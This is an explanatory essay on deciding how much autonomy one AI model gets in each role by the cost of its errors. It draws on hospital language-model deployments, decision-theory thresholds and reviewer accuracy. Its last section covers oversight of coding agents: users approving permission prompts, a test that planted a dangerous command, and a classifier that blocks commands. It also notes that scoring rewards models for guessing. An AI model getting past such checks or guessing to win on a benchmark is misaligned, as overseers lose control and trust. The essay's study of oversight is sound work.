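# Grading AI autonomy by the cost of error when one model serves many roles

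## One model, many roles

Organizations that use AI often give one model several jobs, and a wrong output does far more harm in some of those jobs than in others. Grading autonomy by the cost of error means using the harm a mistake would do to decide, for each job, how far the model may go before a person has to approve. Hospitals, armed forces, banks and online platforms all make such decisions, mostly under other names. The idea predates today's AI, but it matters more now that general-purpose models do work once spread over many single-purpose products. The most common of these models are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarize and draft.

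Suppose a hospital gives one language model three jobs. It answers doctors' questions about a patient's chart, linking every statement to its source. It drafts the discharge summaries that patients take home, which a doctor signs. And it sends medication orders to the pharmacy without anyone checking them first. Now suppose it reads "5 mg in the morning and 5 mg at night, 10 mg in all" and adds all three figures to get 20 mg a day. A doctor who asked about the chart sees an odd number, opens the note and loses a minute. A doctor signing discharge summaries at the end of a shift may miss the error, and the patient may take a double dose for days. If the model orders the drug itself, the patient gets the double dose at once, which can be fatal with a strong opioid.

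The hospital is invented, but a similar mistake occurred at Duke University's health system. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a platform for searching and summarizing patient records that Duke opened to 8,306 clinician accounts in July 2026. That April, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model occasionally misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the errors. Duke changed the task so that the model copies medication information word for word and calculates no doses, and later added the same rule to the instructions that govern every use of Scout. The task was still under evaluation, so no wrong dose reached a patient's chart.

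Duke's ban now covers a doctor browsing a chart as well as one writing a discharge summary. Doctors lose little, because they can add up doses themselves. They would lose more if the ban covered a more valuable ability, because a blanket ban gives up the ability even in jobs where mistakes do little harm. Blanket permission allows it even in jobs where mistakes do serious harm. Deciding job by job avoids both problems but requires more decisions.

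### Roles, grades, authorizations and error costs

A *role* is a job that an organization gives a model, defined by the model's inputs, the action its output triggers, and who checks that output first. An *autonomy grade* states how far the model may go in a role without a person's approval, from advising to acting with no review. An *authorization* is the organization's decision that a model may hold a role at a given grade. *Error cost* is the harm a wrong output does in that role. It has two figures, one for false positives (alarms or actions without cause) and one for false negatives (failures to raise an alarm or act when there was cause), because a needless alarm and a missed haemorrhage rarely do equal harm. Together, the two figures determine how likely the model must be to be right before it makes sense to let it act alone.

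These terms distinguish what a model can do, what it may do and how independently it may do it. The models behind Scout were surely trained on enough medical text to suggest a diagnosis, but Duke limits what Scout may do by not using it to diagnose or recommend treatment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives two examples of how independence differs from capability. A program that can only use a calculator, but runs unsupervised in the background all day, has few powers and a lot of autonomy. A program with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has more power and less autonomy. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the system is.

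Capability still limits how much autonomy a model should get. If a model does a task badly, nobody should authorize it for that task at a grade that lets the bad work through. Capability also varies by task. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, report that most models Stanford Medicine tested did well at writing clinical documents and messages to patients but struggled with clinical decision support. Within the limit set by capability, though, a better test score does not by itself justify more autonomy, since it may only mean that the person approving the model's work has less to correct.

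Duke's rules for saved prompts, which clinicians can store in Scout and reuse, illustrate how an authorization works in practice. A clinician who saves a prompt for personal use needs no further evidence but must check every answer. Before the clinician can share it with up to about five people, a local team must find its answers accurate, complete and relevant more than 85% of the time on at least five patients. For about six to twenty users, Duke asks for at least 30 test runs, which must also cover safety. Sharing a prompt with everyone requires approval from the health system and continuing automated audits.

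Duke requires more evidence as the number of users grows. This makes sense because a faulty prompt does more harm when more people use it. But the number of users is only part of the cost of error, and the thresholds are the same for a prompt that lists old surgeries and one that lists current drugs. The lower thresholds are also loose. With five patients, a prompt must succeed on all five to reach 85%, but one that fails for one patient in three would still pass about one time in eight. At that stage, the clinician who reads the answer mostly protects patients. Yeh and colleagues call the thresholds pragmatic and note that nobody has validated them independently.

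### Why a role is more than a setting

When an organization gives the same model a different role, it changes the consequences of the model's outputs, who sees them first, and which cases the model handles. One good evaluation is therefore not enough for every role.

The consequences of a model's error depend on how its output is used. Stanford's platform, ChatEHR, gives LLMs access to a patient's whole record. Shah and colleagues estimated that its summaries contained, on average, 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). Stanford tells users to verify what they read before they decide anything, and a doctor preparing for a visit can tolerate that error rate. Stanford also uses the platform to screen patients for transfer and to watch for infections after surgery. In these tasks, a misread laboratory value could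 affect where a patient is treated or whether anyone takes a second look. The error rates for summaries do not measure how often this happens, because summarizing is a different task.

Who checks an output matters just as much. Clinicians who knew the conventions of medical notes could see Scout's dose errors. If Duke had given the same drafts to a clerk for approval, a human would still have checked them but would have caught very little.

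A model's reliability also depends on the mix of cases it handles. For example, a model might catch 95% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flag 5% of those who do not. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, 95% of its alarms would be correct. In general screening, where one patient in a hundred has it, only about 16% of the same model's alarms would be correct. Requests also vary by role. At Duke, senior physicians mostly asked Scout for summaries (51% of their tasks), while the largest share of nurses' tasks (43%) asked it to evaluate something or work something out. A test made up of physicians' requests would be a poor measure of how well Scout serves nurses.

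At Duke, Scout's reliability on one task did not carry over to another. In a randomized trial in late 2025, it cut the time clinicians needed for a task by 38% without reducing accuracy by more than the preset margin, and a manual review of 187 of its statements found no fabrications. The dose errors came to light a few months later in discharge summaries. These findings are compatible because misreading a real dose is different from inventing one, and a clean sample of 187 statements cannot rule out a fault that occurs once in a hundred. The trial was good evidence for the work it covered, but finding the dose errors took a test of the discharge task.

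Research on medical LLMs supports the same conclusion, although most of it measures models on test cases rather than in clinics. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a comparison in which o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, outperformed attending physicians on real emergency cases at every stage of diagnosis measured. Yet o1 was not significantly better than the physicians at including the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a triage system exists to catch. This does not mean o1 was worse than the physicians at catching them, and newer models may do better. But because a model can be better overall without being clearly better at avoiding the most harmful errors, an organization that wants a model for triage has to measure those errors directly.

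*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested LLMs on three kinds of clinical recommendation. The models came close to physicians on clean cases, but they were more likely than physicians to recommend unnecessary care and were swayed more by clinically irrelevant changes in the patient's gender or tone. A nurse who reviews each recommendation can correct for excess caution, whereas a model that booked appointments by itself would give them to people who did not need them.

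A single accuracy figure hides such differences. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, therefore scores models by an expected cost of deployment that counts dangerous errors more heavily than harmless ones. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that some differences between a test and a clinic cannot be resolved by any test, however well designed, such as whether the outcome being scored is a fair proxy for the one patients care about. If so, part of the evidence for an authorization can only come from observing the model in the role, at a grade low enough that its mistakes do little damage.

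### Grading a role and grading a system

Much of this thinking comes from human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A payment system might therefore gather and analyse transactions without human help but leave a person to decide whether to stop a payment and to carry out that decision.

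They graded the choice of action on a ten-level scale that Sheridan had earlier developed with William Verplank. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At level five it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it in time. At level ten it decides everything and ignores the human. The difference between levels five and six is large when the person is too busy to respond, because the computer then does nothing at level five but acts at level six.

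Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers choose a level of automation for each stage by first considering how it would affect people's workload and grasp of the situation, and whether people might trust the machine too much or lose skills. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and what its decisions and actions could cost, and revise the level if necessary. Grading by error cost puts that cost first, because it changes most when one model moves from one job to another.

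An experiment with simulated air combat illustrates the value of treating the stages separately. In one condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Tracking errors were significantly larger with no automation than with either partial or full automation. But people responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the researchers concluded that pilots should keep the final decision to fire. They measured tracking and response times, so the experiment supports that division of labour as a way to keep pilots alert, but it does not show whether it prevents wrongful strikes.

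The best-known alternative is a single scale. In *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). The level applies to whichever driving feature is engaged at the time, so one car can have features at several levels, even though people often speak of a "Level 2 car". In that respect the standard is closer to grading a role than its reputation suggests. However, it gives one level to seeing, deciding and steering together. It also leaves out systems that only warn the driver and systems that step in for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking. This may be sensible for driving, but an organization that used the same scale for its AI models would have no level for a model that only raises alarms, which is among the most common roles.

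The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, objected to any use of "levels of autonomy". Its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels, and *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) calls the levels "counter-productive" because they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. They also wrongly imply that a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission. The task force proposed dividing each function explicitly between human and computer, and letting the division vary with the phase of the mission and the level of command. It also found that the Pentagon made too little use of proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing. Giving a whole aircraft one grade would make that worse, because caution about weapons would also restrict automatic landing.

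However, splitting a system into stages does not make its performance predictable. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied operators of complex industrial processes in realistic simulators for twenty years, found that human-factors models were of little use in predicting how well people and automation would perform together. Their criticism extends to models of levels of automation. An autonomy grade is therefore best read as a permission, and an organization has to test the model and its checkers to find out how well they perform at that grade.

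### What general-purpose models changed

Three pairs of roles show how the same analysis can lead to actions where mistakes cause very different amounts of harm. In medicine, triage moves a scan up the radiologist's queue, while diagnosis identifies the patient's condition and so determines the treatment. In the armed forces, reconnaissance finds and identifies a target, while a strike destroys it. Online, flagging sends a post, payment or login to someone for review, while blocking stops it.

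When each of these jobs had its own software, the limits of each product largely kept the jobs separate. A tool that could only look for one kind of bleeding on a scan could not write diagnoses, and testing the tool meant testing the role. General models weaken this arrangement even in regulated medicine. In January 2026, Hall reported in *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc* that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared a single product to look for 14 conditions on CT scans. Aidoc built the product on its own general model, and according to CTech, a technology news site, it lets radiology departments do without a collection of single-purpose tools. The clearance still confines the product to triage, so the model has taken over many detection tasks within the same kind of role.

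Hospital language models have no such boundary. Stanford therefore separates fixed jobs from open ones. By early 2026 it had built seven automations, each of which applies a set prompt to set data. For each one, staff assemble a test set with answers that clinicians have checked, and rerun it whenever the underlying model changes. The chat window cannot be tested this way because, as Shah and colleagues say, no set of benchmarks can anticipate every use. Stanford relies there on training, user feedback and analysis of past sessions. The chat window is also heavily used, with more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026, according to the Shah Lab.

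Judging by Duke's figures, few of these roles have been examined individually. Over 11 months, users gave Scout 80,465 tasks with 46,485 different prompts. Only 19% of the tasks used a saved prompt, and two of the 752 saved prompts had completed approval for the whole health system. For most of the rest, Duke had authorized Scout in general, and the clinician who asked for an answer had to judge whether it was safe to use.

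## How the cost of an error sets the confidence a role requires

A clinician deciding whether to rely on one of Scout's answers considers both how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Decision theory makes this judgement explicit with an *action threshold*, the probability of being right above which acting alone costs less, on average, than abstaining or asking a person. The cost of an error in a role determines that role's threshold.

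### Answering or abstaining

Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer, loses L points for a wrong one and scores 0 if it declines to answer. If it is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. Answering is at least as good as declining when this average is at least zero, which means p ≥ L/(1 + L). At L = 1, the model should answer if it is at least 50% likely to be right. At L = 9 the threshold is 90%, and at L = 99 it is 99%.

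*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state such a target in their instructions. It pairs a 50% target with a penalty of 1 and a 90% target with a penalty of 9, which matches the formula. It also pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which looks like a mistake because the formula gives 3.

Abstaining usually has a penalty too. If a model declines to read a scan, somebody else has to read it. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error loses L, and abstaining loses C. A model with probability p of being correct should answer if p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C, which lowers the threshold to (L − C)/(1 + L). *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to score language models. With L = 9 and C = 2, the model should answer at 70% confidence instead of 90%. If abstaining loses as much as an error, the model should always answer.

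The rule predates language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best policy for a recognition system that may reject an input instead of labelling it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives a version in which a correct label costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The system should then reject an input if its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less.

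This is the same threshold on another scale. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + L less, so c equals 1/(1 + L) and 1 − c equals L/(1 + L). The best decision is the same on both scales because, as Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, it does not change if one multiplies every cost by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each.

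### Unequal errors

In many roles, the model's decision is whether to act, so false positives and false negatives need separate costs. Elkan's rule is to choose the option with the lower expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, the model should act when the probability that action is warranted is at least FP/(FP + FN), where FP and FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the model should raise the alarm once that probability reaches 1%.

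Elkan points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because that may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 3.8%, and a $20 payment only when it exceeds 34%. The operating point (the cut-off that turns the model's score into a decision) therefore has to change with the payment amount.

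Deciding when to call in a person also requires a separate threshold for each kind of error. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert's review at 1. If the expert is never wrong, a "safe" prediction needs review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "too warm" prediction only when it exceeds 33%.

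### Adding a reviewer

Suppose a review costs r per case and leaves a share h of all cases wrong. L is now the cost of a wrong output in the same units as r, and a right output costs nothing. A model with error rate e costs eL per case if it acts alone and r + hL if its outputs are reviewed. Acting alone is cheaper when eL < r + hL, or equivalently when e < r/L + h. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements.

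The table applies it to a model that is wrong in 5% of cases, with reviews that cost 1 each and leave 2% of cases wrong.

| Cost of an error (L) | Acting alone is cheaper below an error rate of | Cost per case, acting alone | Cost per case, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3% | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 50 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 2.001% | 5,000 | 2,001 |

The model qualifies to act alone in a role where an error costs as much as ten reviews, but not in one where it costs as much as a thousand. The break-even point is about 33 reviews, because reviewing a hundred cases removes three errors.

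*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a similar calculation in 540 sessions. The reviewer's instructions set the time lost at three minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, so a full check took 27 minutes and saved time on average when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two at an error rate close to 4.5%.

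The cost of a review, however, depends on how much other work is waiting for the same person. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the delay to that work as part of the cost. If a hospital asks its radiologists to check a new role, reviews in every role they already check cost more, because each one delays more work.

### Why high stakes are not enough

As the cost of an error rises, r/L shrinks towards zero, and the tolerable error rate falls towards h but never below it. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases and review would leave 2% wrong, the model should act alone, whether an error loses ten dollars or kills someone, because review would cost money and double the errors. High stakes justify spending a lot on review only if it lowers the error rate. An organization therefore has to measure h before it can claim that human review makes a role safer.

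Yu and colleagues simulated reviewers with different levels of accuracy. On the days their system sent for review, the river model was right 93.05% of the time, so a reviewer had to do better than that to improve accuracy. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. A reviewer only has to beat the model's accuracy on the cases it hands over, so a fairly ordinary reviewer can still help if the model hands over only its hardest cases.

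A reviewer can reduce harm even while making more errors than the model. In the same simulation, a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time reduced the average cost per day from about 2.6 to 1.6. Many of the reviewer's mistakes were low-cost false alarms, and the reviews caught some very high-cost misses. So h should measure harm, with misses and false alarms weighted separately. But lowering the model's cut-off for a warning, with no reviewer, reduced the cost to 0.6, so an organization should adjust the cut-off before it pays for reviews.

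The reviewer formula compares acting with and without a reviewer, but omits the option of not acting. Under the first scoring rule, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 99, so the threshold is 99%. A reviewer who leaves 2% of cases wrong achieves only 98%. If abstaining scores zero, neither the model alone nor the model with its reviewer is good enough. When a role is dangerous and the available check is weak, it is often better to withhold the role or limit the model to advice.

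### When the model's confidence is wrong

All these formulas use the probability of being right, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to it. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they are in practice.

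Language models tend to err in the dangerous direction, by overestimating their chance of being right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), this overconfidence is systematic, and far fewer than 90% of the answers they give with 90% confidence are correct. Common tests may encourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, since a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. Telling a model the penalty for mistakes does not reliably fix this. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found in *Honesty over Accuracy* that it barely changed how often leading models declined to answer.

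Developers can calibrate a model's confidence by comparing it with known answers, but the calibration may not carry over to other cases. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, calibrated the confidence of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 500 trivia questions. They released only answers whose calibrated confidence exceeded 65% or, in a stricter run, 85%. On new questions from the same collection, 23.0% of the released answers were wrong. On a different collection, 63.6% were wrong, and the system would have scored better by never answering. Automatic grading marked some valid answers wrong, but the system still scored below zero on the second collection after people rechecked a sample.

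The river model failed in a similar way. At ten other river stations it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days, yet Chow's rule, applied to the model's own confidence, sent at most 36% of days for review. Yu and colleagues had added a safeguard that flags inputs unlike the training data. It flagged every day at every station, which prevented unreviewed errors but left nothing automated. A confidence score is evidence of a model's reliability in a role only after someone has calibrated it on that role's cases. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the probabilities when only the frequency of positives has changed.

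Roles where errors cost more also require more evidence. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,995 independent test cases with no errors. The same formula gives 24 error-free cases for the 12% tolerance in the table and 142 for the 2.1% tolerance. A team that has tested a model on 50 cases may have enough evidence for a role where errors cost little, but not nearly enough for one where they cost a lot.

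### Errors that cluster, spread or cannot be undone

If each error does a fixed amount of harm, the average cost of a set of decisions is the same whether or not the errors are independent. Dependence still matters for review and testing. A blurred scan may cause both the model and the radiologist to make mistakes, so h can be much higher on the cases the model gets wrong than on the reviewer's ordinary work. Lonkar notes that treating several pages of one bank statement as separate trials overstates how much a test has shown.

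Clustered errors are also harder for an organization to handle than scattered ones. Suppose a bank's model processes 10,000 payments a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If the errors are scattered, the bank receives about 100 complaints a day, which a service team can settle. If a fault instead spoils every payment on one day in a hundred, the average error rate is the same, but 10,000 customers need help at once. Giving one model many roles increases this risk because the same fault can appear in all of them.

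Errors can also compound when a model acts on the results of its earlier unreviewed actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Partial review can then be the best policy, whereas without this effect it is best to review everything or nothing. In the paper's example, a model whose expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review should act alone in 78% of cases. When the expected harm is 80% of the cost of a review, that share drops to 8%. These figures assume that review removes all harm, so they overstate the benefit of review.

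Averages are least satisfactory when an error is irreversible. They can let good performance in one respect hide failure in another, and Lonkar proves that any weighted average can do this. For example, if payment amounts make up 20% of a score, software that gets every amount wrong and everything else right scores 80%, which ranks it above software that is right 70% of the time on everything. The chance of at least one error also grows with repetition. A model with an error rate of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a thousand independent cases. The organization can budget for mistakes it can refund, but if one mistake could destroy the organization or kill someone, the chance that it ever happens may matter more than the average cost.

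### Rights and accountability

Expected-cost reasoning adds up harms and benefits across different people, so small benefits to many can outweigh a serious wrong to one. Someone whose bank wrongly freezes their account can object that saving other customers time doesn't justify it. They can also demand that a person with the power to reverse the decision explain it and answer for it. On this view, an organization may owe people a human decision even if humans make more mistakes than the model.

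That claim does not depend on the number of errors, so a lower error rate would not refute it. In the earlier example, though, the model alone was wrong in 1% of cases and review left 2% wrong, so requiring review would mean one more wrong decision per hundred people. Some would accept the extra errors to have an answerable decision-maker, but an organization that does so should not describe the review as a safety measure. Accountability also does not require a person to approve every case. A named person can set the limits for a role, hear appeals and answer for the results, much as Lonkar makes a "workflow owner" responsible for choosing the tolerable error rates.

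Organizations can meet part of the objection by constraining the calculation. The simplest constraint is a hard limit that bars a model from acting alone in certain roles, regardless of the estimates. It requires no figure for L, and nobody can use an optimistic forecast to override it. But it gives up any good the model would have done by acting alone, and it protects people only if the human who decides instead is more reliable or more accountable.

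A worst-case rule compares options by their worst outcomes and ignores the average. It suits roles where nobody can estimate the probabilities. It offers little guidance when every option can end in death, as when a patient may die from needless surgery or from going without surgery they need. Yu and colleagues' safeguard is a milder version. For inputs unlike the training data, it assumes at least a 50% chance of error, however confident the model is. If the reviewer never errs, this sends the case to a person whenever an error costs more than twice as much as a review.

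Separate limits for each type of error prevent good performance on one type from offsetting poor performance on another. Lonkar sets a maximum rate for each critical type of error, such as a wrong amount or a debit read as a credit. The software may act alone only if even a pessimistic estimate of each rate is within its limit. If no cut-off satisfies all the limits without overloading the reviewers, the software is not allowed to act alone. Abstentions can also be limited. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimizes cost while keeping the share of rejected cases below a set value.

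Setting a budget for errors still implies a penalty for each one. Lei and colleagues prove that capping the number of needless refusals has the same effect as applying a fixed penalty to each refusal. A bank that limits wrongful account freezes is also setting a penalty for each one, which it can estimate from the extra fraud that occurs under the limit. The advantage of a budget is practical, since people may agree on a limit when they could never agree on a penalty.

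### Estimating costs and deciding whose costs count

Elkan points out in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) that costs differ from case to case and are often unknown, so organizations have to estimate them, as they do probabilities. Refunds and staff time have prices. Elkan notes that costs need not be money and can include wasted time or the severity of an illness, but all must be measured against a common baseline.

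Elkan shows how easily a cost table can go wrong, using a well-known set of loan data. The data's table assigns a bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and nothing for the other two outcomes. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The table counts a missed profit as a cost and leaves out the profit on a good loan. Correcting it would not change which applicants the bank refuses, those with more than a one-in-six chance of default. But the uncorrected totals are wrong, and they could mislead the bank if it compared two roles with different mixes of customers.

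Harms without a market price are easier to compare than to measure. Lei and colleagues had language models look at four questions at a time and pick the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model turned these choices into a cost for each question. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one based on the choices of 25 people. However, comparisons give only the ratios between costs, so Lei and colleagues had to choose the scale. They set the median cost at twice the value of a right answer, which implies a confidence threshold of 67% for the median question if abstaining carries no penalty. If they had set it at 20 times, the threshold would be 95%.

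An organization can also work backwards from its current practice. If nobody read the answers before acting on them, Duke's 85% bar for sharing a saved prompt with a few colleagues would make sense only if a wrong answer did less than six times as much harm as a right one did good. For a list of a patient's current drugs, the harm from a wrong answer seems far greater than that.

A rough estimate of an error's cost is often enough to choose a policy. Yu and colleagues varied the cost of a missed warm day from 1 to 500 reviews. When a miss cost the same as 5 reviews, their review policy cost slightly more than letting the model act alone. At 10 reviews, it cost 19% less. A manager who knows only that a miss costs more than 20 reviews can therefore choose between those two policies.

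For the same model with the same error rate, the confidence required depends heavily on whose losses are counted. In Elkan's card example, the bank bears the cost of fraud and counts a refused customer as a $20 loss, so its threshold for refusing a $1,000 payment is 3.8%. If the law made someone else pay for the fraud and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 67%. If the bank still paid for fraud but counted $200 for the harm to a customer stranded without a working card, the threshold would be about 18%.

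## What a human check takes off the cost of an error

When a model only advises and a person makes the final decision, the model's errors cost little only if that person can recognize a wrong output and has the time, information and standing to overrule it. If so, the only loss is the minute it takes to reject the output. Many organizations take these conditions for granted and assume that errors cost little as long as the model only advises.

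The value of a check depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many the reviewer adds. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but introduces errors into a share s of the correct outputs. The share of cases that are wrong after review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s, which is h in the earlier reviewer formula. If e is 5%, c is 50% and s is zero, review halves the errors to 2.5%. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 1% of the correct outputs, 3.45% of cases are wrong after review.

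Human review becomes harder to justify as models improve, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they could make wrong. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer corrects half of those errors, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove once they make more than about 0.5% of the correct outputs wrong.

### Whether reviewers recognize errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Researchers usually measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the other 40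 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably lose its users' trust. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how strongly advice can sway an expert than of how often it does so in a clinic.

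Language models also give reasons and cite sources, which should make their errors easier to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians and 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

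In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians who found no support in the citations kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not assign support at random, so physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read its citations more generously. Still, a convincing citation clearly did not protect these physicians from a wrong answer.

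The physicians did better with the model than without it, but a reviewer also has to do better than the model alone. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that the model was right on about 88% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations. The physicians were right in 82.6% of their final decisions. The two percentages cover slightly different sets of questions, and results on exam questions may not carry over to patients. Still, accepting every model answer would probably have produced fewer errors than the physicians' review did.

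Randomized trials of diagnosis have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources but were not clearly better than the AI alone. To find out whether doctors make the model safer, a hospital therefore has to compare assisted doctors with the model alone, because comparing them with unassisted doctors only shows whether the model helps doctors.

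### Time, information and standing

A reviewer who could catch an error may not have time to look for it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts. People also defer more to an output when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. Organizations often bring in a model because the work is heavy or difficult, so reviewers are likely to face both problems.

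How much a human check reduces the cost of an error also depends on the kind of help the model gives. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action. A model that recommends a treatment is already choosing an action, even if a doctor makes the decision, so it is a mistake to treat all advisory roles as equally safe. The experiments predate language models, which can make analysis and recommendation harder to separate by putting both in the same paragraph.

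More information does not always help the reviewer. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarizes, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Another study found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation helps a reviewer only if it gives them something to check against other evidence.

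There is less evidence about standing. The physicians in Chanda's study could reject the model's answer without consequences. An employee who must justify every departure from a recommendation, or who expects blame for overruling a model that turns out to be right, has less freedom. But a doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful than a volunteer answering exam questions. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate how often staff would overrule a model at work.

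### What approval rates for coding agents show

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, often after asking the user for permission, so their makers can record how people respond to a very large number of requests. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

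A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless or that the commands they approve are safe. If 97% of the proposed commands are acceptable, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. But users with the same approval rate may be refusing harmless commands and approving dangerous ones. To measure what reviewers catch, somebody has to know in advance which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If real users did no better, requiring their approval would remove less than a seventh of the expected harm from such commands.

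The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they had no project of their own to lose. Developers protecting their own work may be more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing the prompts with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews commands. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

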